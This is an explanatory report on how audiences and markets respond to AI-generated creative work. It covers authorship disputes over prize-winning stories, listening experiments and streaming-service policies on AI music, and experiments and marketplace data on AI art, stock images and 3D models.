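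Drafts are much better evidence because they record how a text developed. They aren't conclusive, since someone could type generated text in stages, alter a file's dates or have a model invent earlier versions. Both prizes also used interviews, which make such faking harder because a cheat would have to explain hundreds of small choices. A more common problem is that honest writers may have few drafts to show, because some overwrite the same file, throw away handwritten pages or dictate. Writers can't create an honest record after being accused, so people who enter competitions now have a reason to save every version.

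Drafts also have a disadvantage in public argument because readers mostly know them through the organisers' summaries, while anyone can repeat a scan for two dollars. This may be why people still believe a score after a careful review has contradicted it. It would help to let an independent expert publish a fuller account of the drafts, with the writer's agreement.

The Foundation's objection to detectors was stronger for the thousands of unpublished entries than for the five stories that *Granta* had put online and strangers had already scanned. For those five, a score could have been one piece of evidence among several. The Caine Prize's rules for 2027 allow for this. *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells writing software, reports that the prize requires a writer's consent before any scan. AI-generated text is ineligible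 even after rewriting, as are AI translations, but writers may use spelling and grammar tools. The prize also plans to publish its procedure for handling future concerns, so an accused writer will at least know what evidence they may be asked about.

A writer's established style might offer another kind of proof. James O'Sullivan, quoted by Global Voices, suggests comparing how often a disputed text and the writer's other work use common words such as "the" and "of". Kundizeza objected to a looser comparison of styles, telling the Associated Press that writers change styles and improve over the years (*Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, Daily Sitka Sentinel).

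Frontier models can now recognise some authors from a single text, but this mostly helps writers who are already famous. Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of every new story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site, but of only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. A match can also be faked, because models can imitate writers they recognise. Competitions like the Commonwealth's exist largely to find newcomers, and a newcomer without saved drafts would have no recognisable style to offer as evidence instead.

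## AI songs in listening tests and on streaming services

Listeners in one study offered less money for a song when they knew that AI had composed it, although an AI label made no measurable difference to what readers would pay for the end of a short story. The song study was the last of three with German-speaking participants that Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) report in *When Music is Made by AI*.

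### Three studies of German-speaking listeners

The first study surveyed 2,000 people in two waves, in 2018 and 2021. Most didn't object to AI-generated music. Few can have heard much of it then, so the survey mainly records opinion before the current controversy.

The second study, in 2024, had 425 people listen to AI-generated electronic dance music, with or without vocals. Those who learned that AI had made it rated the songs and playlists no lower than the others did. A sample of this size can rule out only a fairly large drop in ratings. If half the participants learned that the music was AI-generated and each gave one rating, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.27 standard deviations. That is close to the 0.28 drop Abel and Johnson found for their story, and a drop half as large would usually have gone undetected.

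The third study, also from 2024, had 1,248 participants who regularly listened to pop or electronic dance music. The researchers varied whether a person or an AI had made a song and whether they told the listener which. Participants said how likely they were to play the song again, and the researchers measured how much they were willing to pay to listen to it. Most couldn't tell the two kinds of song apart. Participants who were told nothing slightly preferred the AI songs, but were willing to pay the same for both kinds. Being told that a song was made by AI made participants less willing to replay it or pay for it. In their summary for the website ProMarket, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement write that this drop came mainly from pop listeners.

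The experiment had nearly twice as many participants as Abel and Johnson's, which may be why it detected an effect on payment. Another possible reason is that someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, while a listener can easily play another song.

### Why dance music showed a smaller penalty

Fans of dance music may care less about who made it, or they may already have suspected AI. The earlier value model helps to separate these explanations. The truth about an AI song removes the partial credit that an unlabelled song gets for possibly being human-made, while the truth about a human song raises that credit to the full amount:

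fall for the AI song = believed chance of a human maker × provenance value

rise for the human song = (1 − believed chance of a human maker) × provenance value

Suppose pop and dance listeners both place a value of 3 on human authorship. Pop listeners think an unlabelled song has a 90% chance of being human-made, while dance listeners, who are used to synthetic sounds, think the chance is 40%. Disclosing that a song is AI-made then lowers its value by 2.7 for pop listeners but only 1.2 for dance listeners, although both groups care equally about human authorship. Adding the fall for AI songs to the rise for human songs gives 3 in both genres, so an experiment that labels both kinds of song can show whether dance listeners care less about human authorship or are just more likely to assume that a song is AI-made.

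An older paper, *AI Composer Bias*, found a similar difference between genres. Telling people that an AI had composed a piece made them like it less if it was classical, but not if it was electronic. The researchers suspected this was because electronic music already sounded like AI. If they were right, the small penalty for dance music is weak evidence of how much its fans value human musicians.

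### Whether listeners can hear the difference

The songs in the German experiments date from 2024, and song generators have improved since then. *Melody or Machine* (2025), a paper on detecting AI music, includes a blind comparison in which people heard two songs at a time. The researchers turned the choices into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess, in which:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^−(A's score − B's score)/400)

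Songs from the generator Udio in the researchers' own collection scored 1,093, while Udio songs from another research collection scored 887. With a gap of 206 points, the first set would beat the second about 77% of the time, which shows how much such results depend on which AI songs the researchers use. Several sets of AI songs also scored higher than the human songs for realism.

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) found a correlation of 0.78 between how human a piece seemed and how much people liked it. Pieces from Suno, one of the leading song generators, seemed more human than those from Stable Audio. The correlation doesn't show why realism and enjoyment go together. A human-sounding voice may make a song more enjoyable, but people may also assume that a song they enjoy is human, as *Beauty Is Human* suggests.

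*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used songs made by ordinary Suno users so that the researchers wouldn't choose the AI songs themselves. Participants heard an AI song and a human song and had to say which was which. They were right more often when the two songs were similar, and mostly explained their choices by the vocals and technical details, which are probably easier to compare in similar songs. AI songs are probably harder to spot in everyday life, because someone listening to a playlist has no similar human song to compare with each one. Listeners in *Exploring listeners' perceptions of AI-generated and human-composed music for functional emotional applications* (2025), which used calm and upbeat music, mentioned repetition, beat and melodic timing, but interpreted these features differently.

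The best-known figure comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for the French streaming service Deezer in November 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that participants heard two AI songs and one human song, and that 97% couldn't tell the difference. If success meant classifying all three songs correctly, the 3% success rate is far below the 12.5% expected from tossing a coin for each song.

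People may have assumed that most of the songs were human. If someone calls each song human 80% of the time, regardless of how it sounds, the chance of getting all three right is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%. So the result could occur even if AI songs don't sound more human than human songs. It does suggest that people give unlabelled songs a lot of credit for being made by humans, and labelling a song as AI takes that credit away.

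### Liking a song and playing it again

Two American researchers, Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe, ran newer experiments for *Liking Without Endorsing*, a paper in *Psychology & Marketing*. According to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026), 88% of people said they preferred human-made music in general. After listening for up to a minute, people rated an AI song just as highly when it was labeled AI as when it was labeled human. But even those who enjoyed AI music were 15% to 25% less willing to endorse it by replaying the song, looking up the artist or sharing it.

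This fits the German findings fairly well, since willingness to replay or pay for a song also concerns what people do after hearing it. A drop in replays matters a lot on a streaming service. Suppose that after each play of a human song, a listener has an 80% chance of playing it again. The expected number of plays is 1 / (1 − 0.8), or 5. If an AI label lowers the chance of each replay by a fifth, to 64%, the expected number falls to 2.8, a drop of 44%. This assumes people do what they say they will, and many would probably forget the label after a few plays.

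An AI label may also change how people experience music. Wu and Holmes (2026) found that listeners engaged less deeply with music they believed an AI had composed, and imagined less of a story as it unfolded, even when a person had composed it. The researchers suggested that the label leads people to infer that the music "lacks meaning or intensity", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. A listener could still find such music pleasant, so this finding doesn't contradict the equal ratings in *Liking Without Endorsing*.

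In one experiment, students in Singapore heard eight pop songs from Suno, and an AI label lowered neither their ratings nor their stated likelihood of buying a song. They reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy when the songs were labeled as AI, according to PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias*. The sample was small, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest fall in willingness to buy. The result still counts against the idea that pop listeners everywhere react as the German ones did.

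### What people upload and what people play

AI songs make up a large share of new music on streaming services but a small share of listening. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that they account for about a third of monthly uploads to Apple Music but less than 0.5% of listening. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to Wendel. These tracks get 1% to 3% of streams.

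Other figures for new music vary. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that 43% of the tracks Tidal, a smaller service, received over 90 days were wholly AI-generated, as were more than 60% of those it received on 6 November 2026. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) reports that the music-promotion company SubmitHub scanned more than a million songs released in July and classified 23.2% as fully AI-generated and another 15.3% as AI material that people had modified. Each figure depends on the company's detector and on which uploads that company received.

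Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts, usually to collect royalties. If that rate still applies, real listeners account for as little as 15% of the 1% to 3% of Deezer streams that go to AI tracks. That is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer, which is close to Apple's figure.

This kind of fraud is attractive because AI songs are cheap to make. Friedrichsen and colleagues point out that a million songs with one stream each earn as much as one song with a million streams. Spreading fake plays over thousands of tracks may also make an uploader harder to notice. Many AI uploads were therefore never meant to attract an audience.

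### Why these shares don't measure taste

Apple's two percentages describe different sets of songs, so they don't show that listeners have tried AI music and rejected it. The upload share covers only new songs, while the listening share covers the whole catalogue, and most listening goes to older songs. New human songs also compete with decades of recorded music.

Most new uploads, whether made by humans or AI, also get hardly any listeners. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University paper about Spotify, notes that human artists often need six months to a year to see results on the service. The average for human songs depends heavily on stars who already have millions of fans.

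The table shows how much these two facts could matter. It uses Apple's figures and treats AI's share of listening as exactly 0.5%. The remaining assumptions use invented numbers: this year's songs get 10% of all listening, and established artists get 90% of the listening to this year's human songs but make up a negligible share of uploads.

| Human songs included | Share of all listening | Streams per new human upload, compared with AI uploads |
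|---|---|---|
| All human songs, old and new | 99.5% | About 100 times as many |
| This year's human songs | 9.5% | 9.5 times as many |
| This year's human songs, without established artists | 0.95% | 0.95 times as many |

Under these assumptions, listeners play an AI upload slightly more often than one by an unknown human. The true gap could be larger or smaller, but Apple's two percentages are consistent with listeners strongly disliking AI songs or not disliking them at all.

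AI music's low share of streams is partly a result of Deezer's recommendation policy. Since 2025, Deezer has kept the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so listeners find them mainly through searches, links and other people's playlists. Services also count undetected AI tracks as human, which makes the AI share look even lower.

A band usually releases only the few songs it thinks are good, while someone with an AI generator can upload hundreds without listening to them. The average AI upload may therefore be dull even if a careful user could make songs that many people would enjoy.

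A streaming service could measure taste directly with an experiment. It would choose several thousand new songs by human and AI acts with no following, match them by genre and length, and put them in the recommendations of randomly chosen listeners. It would then compare how often people finished, saved and returned to each kind of song over the next month. Because the service decides who hears each song, fame and promotion couldn't explain any difference.

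The service could also vary whether listeners see a label before the first play or only after it, which would measure the label's effect without hiding a song's origin for long. It should run the test once with randomly chosen uploads, to show how much listeners value the average upload, and once with songs that editors consider good, which would be more relevant to a musician who competes with the best AI songs.

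Such a test would provide evidence about listeners' preferences that prices can't. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whatever she plays. If she knows which songs are human, even a slight preference for them could decide her choice, as it could between two novels at the same price.

### AI music that listeners don't know they have

Many listeners don't know that their playlists include AI-generated music. In the second Deezer–Ipsos survey, which covered 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) compares this with Deezer's own data. Of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists.

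The 74% comes from survey participants and the 57% from new Deezer customers, who may have unusually large music collections or strong opinions about AI. If the two groups were alike, between 31% (74 + 57 − 100) and 57% of users would be wrong about their playlists.

The 57% is also compatible with very little AI listening. If each new customer brought 1,000 tracks and each track had a 0.08% chance of being AI-generated, 55% of new customers would have at least one AI track (1 − 0.9992¹⁰⁰⁰).

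An AI song in a playlist is better evidence that someone likes it than a single stream is, because the listener, or whoever compiled the playlist, chose to keep it. But most people in the survey believed they had no AI songs in their playlists, so having one isn't evidence that a listener is fine with AI music.

In the survey, 80% of respondents wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 60% thought that fully AI tracks should stay out of the main charts. Among streaming users, 72% wanted to know when a service recommended fully AI music and 41% would like to filter it out, but 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Deezer has a commercial interest in these answers because it licenses its AI detector to other companies.

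Attitudes differ by country and may be changing. In Brazil, 61% thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries. In the United States, the share who thought so fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%. The penalty for AI labels could therefore be larger among Americans now than in the earlier experiments, although people's opinions of AI as a tool don't reliably predict how they will react to a particular song.

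### How AI acts reached the charts

The Velvet Sundown was an early sign that AI music could find an audience quickly. In 2025, the fictional band attracted nearly a million Spotify listeners within a few weeks, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine*. Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026) reports that the band's creators distributed AI-generated photographs of musicians who did not exist. The creators eventually disclosed that they had used AI, but Spotify didn't require them to, and many early listeners presumably thought the band was real.

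Later the same year, "Walk My Walk" by the virtual artist Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads in the United States. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) notes that a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart, because few people still buy downloads. A song that topped a Swedish Top 50 in 2026 had a much larger audience, with more than five million Spotify streams in a few weeks, according to ArtistDirect's *AI Music Ecosystem Expands* (2026).

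"Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, in the summer of 2026. The rapper and his producer denied that AI had made it. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) describes evidence to the contrary. Another producer easily recreated the vocal style with a song generator called Treblo, and the filename of one "Rubberz" audio file included the generator's former name. Treblo's detector then rated the song "very likely Treblo", and a co-founder said that someone appeared to have used the company's model.

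Some listeners suspected AI before the song came out, so some, but not all, of its audience had heard the accusation. Fenix Flexin was also already known as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia and had shared snippets in advance, which gave the song an advantage that most AI tracks lack. Its success is evidence that AI audio can become a hit, but not that an unknown AI act would have done as well with the same song.

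The biggest success so far was in South Korea. "The Adult I Dreamed Of", by a project called MEOMURU, came out in June 2026 and spread as background music for short videos. On 13 November it became the first AI-generated track to top the main chart of Melon, the country's largest music streaming service, and stayed there for more than a week. According to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026), the song's lyrics about the disappointments of growing up appealed especially to people in their thirties and forties.

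MEOMURU's album description disclosed the AI vocals, but someone who heard the song in a video would have had no reason to look it up. It is unclear how many listeners knew. The project is also AI-assisted rather than fully AI-generated, because two experienced composers wrote the lyrics and planned and edited the song.

On 29 November, the song won *Inkigayo*, a weekly television contest that combines streaming figures with viewers' votes and other scores. The Korea Daily's *AI musician Meomure* (2026) reports that it received 4,883 points for streaming and 1 point from the advance vote, out of a total of 4,997. This looks like a real-life example of liking without endorsing, since people played the song but hardly anyone voted for the act. But the competing songs came from pop groups whose fans often organise to vote for them, and a new act without public performers would probably get few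 votes even if its singer were human. Comparing the song with those by little-known human singers that also spread through short videos would help separate the two explanations.

These acts are also exceptions among a huge number of attempts. Deezer alone detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. A handful of hits shows that AI songs can appeal to a mass audience, but not how the average AI song compares with the average human one.

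Charts may soon become less useful as evidence of demand for AI songs. *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned* (Tate, 2026) reports that Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, called for new chart rules in July 2026. Under their proposal, a song could enter a chart only if people had done most of the creative work, any AI tool used had a licence for the music it was trained on, and nobody had manipulated the streams. If chart companies adopt these rules, AI songs could be missing from the charts even if many people listen to them.

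### Labels, filters and recommendations

The main services have chosen different rules for AI music. The table shows what they had announced by early December 2026.

| Service | What gets a label | Who applies it | What else the service does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | Tracks in which generative AI made a material part of the song | The company that supplies the track | Asks suppliers to review suspected AI tracks |
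| Spotify | Artist profiles that appear to show an AI-generated person | The artist or Spotify's reviewers | Leaves these artists out of recommendations by default |
| Deezer | Fully AI-generated music | Deezer, using its own detector | Leaves these tracks out of recommendations and plans a search filter |

Apple's label is about the recording, while Spotify's AI Persona badge is about the artist's public identity. Spotify says the badge doesn't indicate how the music was made. A real rapper who releases an AI-generated song, as Fenix Flexin seems to have done, therefore wouldn't get the badge and could still appear in recommendations. A woman who sings and records everything herself but uses a photorealistic AI image as her public face might get one.

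Spotify's AI Credits, which artists fill in voluntarily, give information about the music itself. Spotify also gives a Verified badge to artists it has confirmed as real people, and says these artists make up more than 99% of those its listeners actively search for. Verifying people may work better than detecting AI in the long run, because honest musicians have a reason to cooperate. But neither the Verified badge nor the AI Persona badge shows whether a real person used AI to make a song.

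A weakness of voluntary disclosure is that uploaders have a clear incentive to lie. An honest uploader gets a label that makes people less willing to replay the song, and some services also exclude it from recommendations. In SubmitHub's scan, submitters had declared 31% of the AI songs not to be AI-generated, though SubmitHub's detector may have wrongly flagged some of these.

Streaming services label AI music inconsistently. An internal report from a major record company, obtained by *The Guardian*, found unlabeled AI tracks with millions of plays. Houghton (2026) reports in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* that the same release could be labeled on one service but not on another, as happened with music by the AI acts Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue. The internal report rated Deezer the most consistent, but Deezer still misses some tracks because uploaders use software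 to remove the traces its detector looks for.

This inconsistency could mislead listeners. If a service labels most AI songs, people will start to treat a missing label as a sign that a person made the song. In the value model, unlabelled AI songs would then get more credit for human authorship than they did before the service used labels. A service that introduces labels therefore has to catch most undisclosed AI songs, or it will make hiding the use of AI more rewarding.

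Excluding AI acts from recommendations goes further than labelling them. Geudens (2026) argues in *Music platforms are betting on human slop* that the policy protects human producers rather than listeners' taste, since services already have ways to deal with spam and bad music. The third German study partly supports this argument, because listeners preferred the AI songs when they didn't know which songs were AI-made. But the same listeners wanted to hear the AI songs less once they knew, and a service could reasonably give more weight to what people want when they are informed. It could also label AI songs, keep recommending the good ones and let each listener decide.

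Deezer plans to add a filter before the end of 2026 that lets users exclude all detected AI music from search results. In the survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like a filter, and the share of Deezer's users who switch it on will show how many care enough to change a setting. That share will probably be lower than 41%, partly because most people never change their settings and partly because Deezer already keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations.

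Deezer has also announced that it will delete AI tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for six months, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. Tidal has chosen the strictest policy of the larger services. It announced that from 9 December 2026 it would reject and remove wholly AI-generated tracks but still accept AI-assisted ones.

### What musicians accept

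Musicians often make the same distinction as Tidal. In a survey of 1,792 creative professionals by Uppbeat, which supplies music and other material to online creators, only 6.7% found fully AI-generated content acceptable, while almost 60% were happy to use AI assistance. Respondents aged 16 to 24 were the least likely to use AI tools. The survey covered YouTubers and other creators as well as musicians, and *Where Artists Draw the Line On AI* (Houghton, 2026) gives no separate figures for musicians. Musicians in the report used AI for tasks such as promotion, emails and editing clips, but wanted to write and sing their songs themselves.

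Listeners have similar but less one-sided views. In the Deezer–Ipsos survey, 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement. Fewer than half (45%) thought it acceptable for the artist to use AI even for the more technical work of producing, mixing or mastering tracks.

Some successful musicians already use AI in the studio. *Stereogum* mentions that Luke Steele of Empire of the Sun says openly that he uses it, and that Charli XCX's producers used an AI plugin on the last song of an album. According to *The Korea Daily*, the two composers behind MEOMURU told the South Korean newspaper *JoongAng Ilbo* that AI music shocked them at first and that they resisted it. They started the project partly because they felt cautious about suggesting AI to the artists they worked with. Since the song's success, a few companies and artists have asked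 them about making similar tracks.

Their method shows how hard it is to classify songs as human or AI-made. For a single released in late November, they wrote the lyrics, generated melodies with Suno, moved the promising parts into ordinary music software and rewrote the chords and arrangement. They then put the result back into Suno to develop it further. AI generated the lead vocals, while people played the guitars and bass, sang the backing vocals and mixed the recording. The process took about a month.

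Each set of rules would treat this single differently. Apple's definition would presumably require a label, because AI sang the lead part, while Tidal would accept the song because people made much of it. Spotify's badge would depend on how MEOMURU presents itself rather than on the recording. Under the record companies' chart rules, the song's eligibility would depend on whether Suno had the necessary licences and whether the composers' work counted as most of the song. In South Korea, the composers hadn't received any copyright royalties by the end of November, because the national copyright association had withdrawn the guidelines on AI-assisted music that it announced in August.

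## AI pictures and 3D models in experiments and marketplaces

Some listeners rate a song just as highly when it has an AI label but are less willing to play it again. Results for pictures also depend on what participants are asked to do. In one experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, 250 people rated human and AI art on a scale, and in another, 102 people chose between two pictures. People who had to choose tended to prefer the human art, both in how much they liked it and how much they thought it was worth, but the ratings did not reliably show this preference.

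### Why ratings and choices can disagree

People use rating scales differently. One person gives most pictures a 6 and another gives most of them a 3, and these habits can hide a small preference that a forced choice would reveal.

C. Blaine Horton Jr., a doctoral candidate at Columbia Business School, and his colleagues ran six experiments with 2,965 participants for *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023). In the first, 119 people each rated 28 pictures, half of which were randomly given an AI label. The label lowered a person's average rating by only 0.18 points, but if the differences between people follow a bell curve, about 69% of participants gave lower ratings to the pictures labeled as AI.

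An experiment needs only about 31 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting this 0.18-point gap if it compares each person's ratings under the two labels. If each participant sees only one kind of label, it needs about 475, assuming that people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 points (an invented figure). The second design needs more people because the gap is small compared with the differences between generous and strict raters.

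Comparison may also strengthen the preference researchers are trying to measure. Someone who sees "human" under one picture and "AI" under the next is likely to think more about authorship than someone who sees the same label every time. Horton and colleagues found some support for this in their second experiment. Separate groups, totalling 415 participants, saw pictures with AI labels only, saw them without labels, or were told that AI had made some of them but not which ones. Compared with no labels, the AI labels still lowered estimates of price and skill, but no longer clearly lowered ratings of qualities such as complexity and colour. Some of those effects may have remained, since small effects are harder to detect when comparing separate groups.

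Whether a comparative test or a rating is better depends on the situation it is meant to represent. Jacobs and colleagues argue for comparative tests because someone choosing a print or a stock photo usually sees many pictures together, so a slight preference can decide the sale. But someone who comes across a picture at the top of an article has nothing to compare it with, and a rating describes that experience better. A win rate also shows little about how strongly people prefer one picture to another.

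### What the 2023 label experiments found

In their third experiment, Horton and colleagues told 405 people that two oil paintings were for sale at a private gallery. An AI label lowered the estimated value of both paintings but had no clear effect on how colourful or complex people found them. East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* describes a similar pattern in a recent study. Participants responded to human and AI art with similar emotions but thought the human art was worth more. They also found the human art more complex, a difference the gallery experiment did not clearly show.

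Labels may affect people's price estimates more than their enjoyment because people use different evidence for each. Someone can decide whether they like a painting by looking at it, but to guess its price, they also have to think about skill, hours of work and what other people would pay. A participant who doesn't mind AI art may still expect it to sell for less, so a low estimate isn't the same as a low willingness to pay.

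The labels could also help human artists. In three of the experiments, people rated a painting with a human label more highly if the previous painting had an AI label than if it had a human label. One of these experiments used a representative sample of 709 Americans. A gallery or website that sells clearly labelled AI and human art side by side might therefore make the human art look more creative. However, each participant saw only two paintings, and the effect might wear off after people have seen dozens.

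These experiments are a few years old. Image generators have improved since then, which matters less for label effects than for blind comparisons, but attitudes to AI may also have changed. *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that 52% of American adults now feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 38% in 2022.

### People's favourite pictures without labels

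In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by AI, and asked readers which were which. More than 11,000 people took part, and the median participant got 60% right. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both made by AI. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, so they show what a skilled user can produce but are weak evidence of an image generator's average output.

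Chen and colleagues found that participants believed their own favourite picture was made by a person 76.6% of the time, while other participants believed this about the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The pattern held for all 50 pictures, whether a human or an AI had made them.

It also held among people who disliked AI art. Of those with the most negative opinions, 47% named an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the most positive opinions. Picking at random would give 52%. In every opinion group, 33% to 41% of people chose an AI picture that they believed a human had made.

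This fits the idea that people treat enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, but they may also enjoy a picture more because they already think a person made it. Participants named their favourite after making all 50 guesses, so some may have chosen only from the pictures they had marked as human. Chen and colleagues found the same link in the data from the 2024 poetry study, where readers rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, so the order of the questions probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

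### Bidding for prints and mugs

Tom Lane, Harry Pickard, Matthew J. Walker and Timo Heinrich auctioned small art prints and mugs with haiku on them to test whether people would pay more for human work. Their working paper, *A Silver Lining?*, came out in July 2026, according to a notice from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH, *New working paper*, 2026). The notice gives no results, but the auction plan, *Valuing AI Art*, shows how large a premium for human work they could detect.

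Bidders keep whatever they don't spend of their £12, so a careless bid can cost them money. The human pictures came from art students, Newcastle University's library and the Kunsthalle Bremen, a German art museum. The researchers left out signed pictures and any they recognised as famous, so a premium would have to come from human authorship in general and not from an artist's reputation.

Lane, Pickard and Walker had already held a smaller auction in a laboratory. Their 2025 paper on it, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*, reported that bidders were indifferent between human and AI work, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest premium. With the planned 60 bidders in each group and a standard deviation of £2.33 in bids, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about £1.19. The 2026 auctions aimed for 252 bidders in each group, enough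 to detect a gap of about 58p.

Even these auctions could understate what people pay for human art elsewhere. Each bidder sees only human items or only AI items, and Jacobs and colleagues found preferences hard to detect with this kind of design. The researchers also use only pictures whose origin people can't guess, which excludes any whose brushwork makes it obvious that a person painted them. And the winner gets a print, which a machine produces whether the image is by a person or an AI. Someone might pay extra for a canvas that an artist had painted but see little reason to do so for a print.

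### Pictures made with AI's help

Horton and colleagues also asked people to judge art that an artist had made with AI. Participants valued it more than art by AI alone but less than art by a person alone, even when the AI had only assisted. They gave the artist more credit if they had first seen art made by AI alone. Readers of prize-winning stories were harsher, marking down AI-assisted writers about as much as AI alone.

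People sound more accepting when a survey asks about the artist. For *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 Americans whether people who use AI to make art should count as artists. The largest group, 42%, said yes, but only if the person gives the AI significant guidance. Another 13% said yes unconditionally, 31% said no and 13% were unsure. With so few participants, the 42% could be off by about eight points either way.

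The same people were much less positive about art made entirely by AI. More than 62% said they would like their favourite work less if they learned that no humans had been involved, while 32% said their feelings wouldn't change. Their favourites included *The Starry Night* and *Hamilton*, so the question asked them to imagine that a story they already knew about a work they loved was false. In a Pew Research Center poll that Rogelberg mentions, a smaller share, about half, said the same about a painting.

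The survey and the experiments are compatible, because someone can accept an AI user as an artist and still want to pay less for the result. A finished picture also doesn't show whether its maker typed one sentence or spent a week revising and repainting. Bara, a researcher at ETH Zurich, suggests that artists share their prompts and explain where they guided the work themselves. She accepts that this openness may attract criticism, and judging by the experiments, it may also lower the price. Artists who don't disclose their use of AI avoid both risks unless someone finds out.

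### What happened when a stock-image site admitted AI

Businesses, bloggers and journalists use stock images to illustrate their work. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a large stock image site where customers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images, and it began doing so six months later. Sellers had to label these images, buyers could see the labels, and every image cost the same.

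The site kept AI out of images featuring real brands, so Goldberg and Lam compared 395 search terms such as "Starbucks" with more than 1,400 terms where sellers could use AI. They subtracted the change for the brand terms from the change for the other terms to remove the effect of site-wide changes. The sample covered about 3.3 million images and 62,000 sellers.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates from a revised version of the study. The table compares the two.

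| Effect of admitting AI images | Goldberg and Lam, 2025 | Goldberg, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| Active sellers of images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Images sold that were made without AI | −32% | −28% |

Stanford's summary of the study, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), gives lower figures of 78% for new images and 39% for sales. These figures are the study's estimates written as percentages, but the estimates are differences in logarithms. The estimate of 0.786 for new images means an increase of 119%, because e^0.786 is 2.19.

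Buyers didn't avoid the AI images, which seem to have sold about as often as new human images, at the same price and with a visible label. In the 2025 version, the share of new images that sold fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 5.6 points among images made without AI. AI images made up 36% of new work in the open markets, so if they had sold badly, the overall share would have fallen much further than the share for human images. Any premium these customers placed on human work must have been small.

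Human sellers uploaded fewer images, and those images sold less often. In both versions of the study, sales of human-made images fell more than uploads did, which works out at about 15% fewer sales per image.

The number of active sellers of human images fell by about 16% in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start. Sellers who left then had not yet faced any competition and were reacting to what they expected buyers to do. Others may have switched to AI, and the fourth row of the table counts them as losses too. The fall in that row is therefore an upper limit on how many of these sellers gave up altogether.

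The two versions of the study differ most on variety. Goldberg and Lam measured how much the content of new images differed from what each market had already offered. In the 2025 version, they concluded that AI images filled unexplored areas and made the selection more varied. The 2026 version reports that AI images cluster heavily around similar content, which may limit their value to buyers, and that human sellers have responded by moving into niches. Customers may therefore have gained many near-duplicates along with some new choices. Both versions report that average quality rose, partly because weaker human sellers left, but the researchers estimated quality with a model trained on earlier sales, so their estimate reflects how closely an image resembles ones that used to sell.

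The number of new human-made images fell slightly less in markets for pictures of people, by about 17% compared with 23% elsewhere. Goldberg and Lam suggest that legal rules helped human sellers there, because sellers need a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, and a generated face may resemble a real person. AI grew fastest in the smallest markets, where few people had been making images.

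### How AI models sell on CGTrader

A 3D model is a digital object that designers can view from any angle and use in a film, a game, an architect's plan or a 3D printer. CGTrader is an online marketplace with more than two million 3D models. According to its *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), AI-generated models made up 17.6% of uploads, 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue between June 2025 and May 2026.

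The average AI sale brought in about 42% as much as the average sale on the site (1.1 ÷ 2.6). Sellers may have charged less for AI models, or used AI mostly for simple objects that would be cheap anyway.

CGTrader said in a press release that buyers are "voting with their wallets", according to 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market*. But the comparison is less damning for AI models than it looks, because the new uploads compete with a large existing catalogue, as is also the case with Apple Music's figures for AI songs.

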